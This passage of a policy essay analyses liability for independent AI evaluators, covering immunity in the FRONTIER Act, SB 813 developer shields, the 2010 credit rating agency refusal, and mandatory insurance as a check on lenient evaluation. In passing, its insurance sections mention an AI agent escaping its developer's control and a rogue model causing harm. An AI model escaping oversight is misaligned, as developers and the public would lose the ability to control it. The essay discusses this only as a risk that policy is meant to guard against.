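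*D* can be far smaller than the harm. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million for a lenient pass, with a 1% chance of losing $40 million of future business and a 1% chance of a $1 billion judgment. If it could pay the judgment, the expected damages of $10 million would make honesty more profitable. If it has only $20 million in assets and insurance, it goes bankrupt after paying $20 million. Its expected damages are then $200,000, so leniency is still more profitable.

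The threat of a judgment deters a rich evaluator much more than a poor one. Accenture could pay several hundred million dollars, while METR could not. A small evaluator still has some reason to fear a lawsuit, because each side must hand over documents during discovery, and the plaintiff might find messages showing that the evaluator's staff had doubts they never reported.

### The immunity in the FRONTIER Act

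The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would remove nearly all of this pressure. Section 5(q) would make an IVO immune from federal and state claims for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The IVO would only need to have held a licence at the time of the assessment, so one that later lost its licence for bad work would keep its immunity for that work.

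The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other treatments used in public health emergencies. That definition requires more than recklessness. The IVO must have intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. Victims would have to prove both the misconduct and its role in the injury by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. An IVO that had followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations would automatically win.

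Evidence of an IVO's intent will mostly be in its own files, and victims would struggle to get it. They couldn't begin discovery until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. The bill also exempts IVOs' reports to the government from freedom of information requests. Victims could still sue the developer, which gets no immunity, and might obtain some of the IVO's records that way.

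The exception doesn't cover property. If a model destroyed $5 billion worth of data and equipment without injuring anyone, the owners would have no claim against the IVO even if they could prove it had lied. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting important facts, but its fines of up to $1 million per violation per day apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO would lose its licence, and its staff could presumably face prosecution under the general law against lying to federal officials.

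The immunity also applies only to harm large enough for the bill to count as catastrophic, so it protects an IVO better after a large disaster than after a small one. If a model injured 20 people, ordinary state law would presumably decide whether they could sue the IVO.

A more serious flaw is that the immunity would protect an IVO from suits by people harmed by its leniency, but not from a developer suing over a harsh report. A developer that lost sales because an IVO called its safeguards inadequate wouldn't be claiming for losses from a catastrophe, so section 5(q) wouldn't apply. The developer might lose in court, but it could afford the legal costs much more easily than a small IVO. Congress could correct this by protecting critical findings that an IVO makes in good faith.

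The immunity has had little publicity. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers the ban on misrepresentation and the fines for developers but omits the immunity. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill and expects IVOs to do good work because they could lose their licences and because no developer wants an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. The argument about licences is sound if the Under Secretary is willing to revoke them. The argument about reputation is weaker, since a lenient IVO could be quick, competent and cheap.

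### Whether anyone would evaluate without immunity

The best argument for immunity is that nobody sensible would risk unlimited damages for a small fee. A risk evaluation by a dozen people might bring in about $1.4 million. If it carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion judgment, the expected damages would be $10 million, about seven times the fee. Rich firms would stay away, leaving the work to firms with little to lose. A jury would also judge the evaluator after a disaster, when the warning signs look much clearer than they did before.

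A shortage of willing evaluators would be especially harmful under the FRONTIER Act, which requires the largest developers to hire an IVO only once the Under Secretary has licensed one with room for new clients. If fear of lawsuits kept everyone from applying for a license, the requirement would never take effect.

But this argument supports limiting liability, not removing almost all of it. Germany, for example, caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence and sets no cap for gross negligence. An AI evaluator's liability could be capped at ten times its fee, or $14 million in the example above, and the evaluator could buy insurance for that amount. With a 1% chance of liability, this would add only $140,000 to the expected cost of leniency, so capped liability would deter little by itself. But plaintiffs could still obtain discovery, and the evaluator's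 insurer would have a reason to examine the evaluator's methods. Congress could also leave an IVO fully liable for lying, even when the lie leads only to property damage.

The emergency treatments law is also imperfect as a model because it set up a fund to compensate people seriously injured by the treatments. The FRONTIER Act has no such fund, so people harmed in an AI catastrophe would depend on the developer's ability to pay.

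### Shields for certified developers

California considered protecting developers instead of evaluators. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given certified developers "civil immunity" for harm caused by their systems, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The bill's text, as LegiPlex reproduces it, made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage if the certificate was valid when the harm occurred. By May, legislators had weakened this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). They removed the presumption before the bill became law. Connecticut's pilot helps certified companies in court but doesn't shield them completely, according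 to Weil.

| Proposal or law | Who gets the protection | What a victim can still do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The licensed IVO, after a catastrophe | Sue the developer, or sue the IVO for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures |
| SB 813, March 2025 | The certified developer | Very little, while the certificate is valid |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The certified developer | Sue, but prove that the developer was careless despite its certificate |
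| Connecticut's pilot | The certified company, in part | Sue, though certification helps the company's defence |

An evaluator shielded from liability risks less by being lenient, and a lenient verdict is worth more to a developer if passing the evaluation limits the developer's own liability. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages. Full immunity would be worth $50 million a year to it, and a presumption that halves its expected damages would be worth $25 million. Either amount would easily cover the cost of several evaluations. A careful developer that expects to pay only $5 million would gain a tenth as much, so the developers with the most dangerous systems have the most reason to shop for a lenient evaluator.

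Weil adds that a liability shield changes which precautions developers have a reason to take. A developer that may have to pay for harm has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but a developer with a shield has a reason to take only the precautions that the certificate requires. This matters because evaluators don't yet know exactly which precautions to require, and methods in this field still change every few months.

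### The rating agencies' refusal in 2010

After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States tried to make credit rating agencies liable for bad ratings. Securities law lets investors sue accountants and other experts over false statements in the documents for a public sale of securities. An expert can avoid liability by showing that it investigated properly and reasonably believed what it said. Rule 436(g) had exempted the main rating agencies, but Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act abolished that exemption in July 2010. An issuer could then include a rating in those documents only if the agency consented to be named as an expert.

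The rating agencies refused to let issuers use their ratings in public offering documents. This blocked sales of asset-backed securities, because issuers had to disclose the rating if the sale depended on getting one. According to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*, Ford's finance company was about to sell bonds backed by car loans when S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS all withdrew their ratings from these documents.

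The SEC gave way on 22 July, the day the change took effect, when its staff told Ford they wouldn't recommend enforcement against issuers that left ratings out of the documents. This relief was supposed to last six months, but in November the staff extended it "pending further notice". The SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) explains that the rating agencies still refused and registered sales would otherwise have stopped. An industry representative quoted in American Banker's *SEC Extends No Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal* said the entire public market for these securities would have closed in late January without the extension.

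The attorney general of Massachusetts objected that the SEC was undermining a reform Congress had just passed. The temporary relief was still in force more than eleven years later, when ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to withdraw it in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022). They pointed out that financial institutions had paid an estimated $250 billion in settlements over mortgage securities, while the rating agencies largely escaped investors' lawsuits. Governments had more success than investors, and S&P agreed in 2015 to pay about $1.4 billion to settle federal and state claims.

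The agencies may have been able to bear the liability they refused, since accountants accept the same liability every time a company sells securities to the public. But accountants mainly check statements about the past, whereas a rating is a forecast, and a judgement of catastrophic risk from AI is closer to a forecast. Four agencies stopped a market by declining to sign a form, which shows how much power a few private overseers have when the law makes business depend on their cooperation. If a law required AI developers to get a verdict from an evaluator with unlimited liability, three or four evaluators could probably force the government to retreat in the same way. A legislature that wants evaluators to be liable should therefore set terms they can insure against before it makes their verdicts compulsory.

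### More caution, less information

Other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act did increase the legal risk to agencies of issuing a bad rating. They made it easier for investors to bring a fraud case to trial if an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly, and for the SEC to punish agencies. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law passed, using data from 2006 to 2012, to find out whether the agencies became more accurate or just more cautious.

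They found that the agencies became more cautious after the law. After accounting for differences between issuers and changes in the economy, the odds that a bond received a speculative rating rose by 19%. The odds of a false warning, meaning a speculative rating on a bond that didn't default within a year, rose by 84%. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Before the law, a downgrade lowered the price of the company's bonds by about 1.0% and its shares by 2.5%. Afterwards, the drops were about 0.7% and 1.2%.

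Dimitrov and colleagues blame one-sided penalties. An agency that gives a high rating to a company that later collapses may face a lawsuit, but nobody sues over a low rating for a company that survives. The agency therefore lowers its ratings for all companies, and investors learn to discount its warnings. The effects were stronger where Fitch had a small market share, which Dimitrov and colleagues attribute to Moody's and S&P having more future profit to protect there. That explanation depends on using Fitch's share to measure competition, and Bae, Kang and Wang disputed the link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings.

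The term "false warning" is a little harsh. Most companies with speculative ratings don't default within a year, so an agency that lowers its ratings will produce more such warnings even if the lower ratings are justified. The weaker market reaction is better evidence that ratings became less informative. The findings are also weak evidence about expert liability itself, because the agencies avoided it by refusing consent. They cover only corporate bonds, not the structured products whose inflated ratings had prompted the law.

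Studies of other markets partly agree. Jones, Alsakka and colleagues found that European reforms made the ratings of banks and other financial institutions less inflated but led to more unwarranted downgrades and false warnings. By contrast, *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) reports that S&P's ratings of American state governments became higher and more stable after the law. Excessive caution also does harm. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, estimated that after the law passed, companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less than similar unrated companies.

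Liability for AI evaluators would probably also lead to more warnings. Capture has the opposite effect, and a missed catastrophe is so much worse than a false alarm that some extra caution would be worthwhile. But if every report warned of serious danger, officials would start to ignore the warnings, and a captured evaluator could hide a real problem among them.

### Mandatory insurance

An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little for a risk, and loses the client if it charges too much. For this reason, Weil proposes making AI developers carry liability insurance and letting insurers do the job that the FRONTIER Act gives to IVOs. An insurer could employ its own specialists or hire an evaluator, which would answer to a company that loses money when the assessment is wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, so it wouldn't need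 to decide which models are safe.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and estimates a 2% chance each year of paying the full amount. It needs an annual premium of at least $20 million to cover its expected losses. If it charges $20 million because a lenient assessment hid a true chance of 5%, it loses $30 million a year on average. An IVO that made the same lenient assessment would still collect its fee and probably be hired again. The insurer also stays exposed throughout the policy, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to require repairs as a condition of cover.

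Weil offers two precedents. Fire insurers paid when buildings burned down, so they backed the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became UL, when it began testing electrical equipment in 1894. American car insurers fund an institute that rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. The second precedent is closer to AI because pedestrians, like most potential victims of a rogue model, aren't the manufacturer's customers.

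The proposal works only if developers are liable. If a certificate protected a developer from lawsuits, as it would have under early versions of SB 813, the developer's insurer would have almost nothing to pay and no reason to examine the developer closely. The immunity in the FRONTIER Act might also prevent an insurer that relied on a dishonest IVO's report, and then paid out after a catastrophe, from recovering anything from the IVO.

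### Insurers want clients too

A developer could shop among insurers as it can among evaluators. Suppose a developer's expected claims are $20 million a year, and five insurers make honest estimates that vary around that figure with a standard deviation of $5 million. The lowest estimate will be about $14 million on average, and the insurer that made it will probably win the business. Unlike an evaluator, that insurer pays for its mistake, so experienced insurers learn to add a margin.

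Insurers don't always learn in time to avoid large losses. In the years before 2008, the insurer AIG charged far too little for promises to cover losses on mortgage securities, and the US government committed about $182 billion to rescue it. AIG misjudged the danger even though it had a lot of its own money at risk. The staff who win a client may collect bonuses for years before any claim arrives, so their interests can differ from their firm's, as those of Andersen's Houston partners did.

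An insurer may also be a poor source of public warnings. Once it covers a developer, it wants dangerous flaws fixed but doesn't want victims' lawyers to read about them. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would make them liable for false ones. The proposal depends on this disclosure, which developers would probably resist for the same reasons they now give for redacting evaluators' reports.

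Nobody has much data on losses from frontier AI, but Weil argues that insurers covered satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had a long record of claims. They can start with high prices based on things they can observe, such as a model's computing power, test results and uses. Charging more where the evidence was unclear would reward developers for giving evaluators access. Insurers would also renew policies each year and reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new training run or a decision to release a model's weights.

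This is a good answer to the claim that insurers couldn't set a price, but it doesn't show that the price would be accurate. If serious accidents are rare, an insurer can undercharge for ten years and look successful, and competitors have to match its prices or lose clients. A lenient insurer then discovers its mistake no sooner than a lenient IVO, though it pays more for it.

### What AI insurance covers in 2026

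Companies can already buy several kinds of AI insurance. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, Lloyd's underwriters back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and some cyber policies now cover fraud using faked voices or video and security failures caused by AI, according to Weil. Some AI companies have also insured their AI agents. These policies mostly cover fairly ordinary losses, often to the business that uses the product. That business already has a reason to want an accurate evaluation.

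Some insurers are also moving away from AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use new standard wording to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. Frontier developers can get some cover, but not much compared with what they might owe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion of property damage that counts as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act.

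Weil argues that developers have little reason to buy more insurance voluntarily, because bankruptcy would already protect them from the largest claims. Mandatory insurance would make an insurer's money available for those claims. This argument is convincing for a young company with few assets, but less so for Google, whose parent is worth trillions of dollars and could pay far more than any insurer would promise. For Google, insurance would mainly add an outsider with a financial reason to assess its risks accurately. A policy of a few hundred million dollars might be enough for that, as long as Google paid part of each claim and so still had a reason to be careful.

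### Losses no insurer could pay

An insurer has no more reason than a paid auditor to assess the worst outcomes accurately. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million a year. It would have little reason to care if an evaluator missed the danger. Weil accepts this, noting that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and says public oversight must deal with the risks that premiums don't reflect.

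He also argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as better security, containment and monitoring of AI agents, would reduce catastrophic risks. That seems right for theft of a model or for an agent that escapes its developer's control. It seems less likely for biological weapons, because preventing a chatbot from giving customers bad advice does little to stop an expert from using it to help make a weapon. An insurer could reasonably spend most of its effort on frequent claims and leave the rare danger to someone else.

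Weil also suggests that courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. Developers and insurers would then have something to lose before a catastrophe occurs, but developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses from their evaluators. Another of Weil's suggestions is for the government to share extreme losses, as it does for terrorism, where the American scheme limits total payments to $100 billion a year. A public guarantee would help victims, but taxpayers would bear the cost of developers' risks unless developers paid a realistic price for the guarantee.

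His most promising idea for preventing capture is to make every frontier developer pay part of the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe. American nuclear operators have such an arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, though that law also limits their total liability. If seven developers shared a $70 billion loss equally, each would owe $10 billion, including the six that had done nothing wrong. Each would then want its rivals to have strict evaluators, and would have the expertise to recognise a lenient one. But developers might also agree to play down a danger they all shared, so they would be more useful for criticising one another's evaluators than for choosing them.
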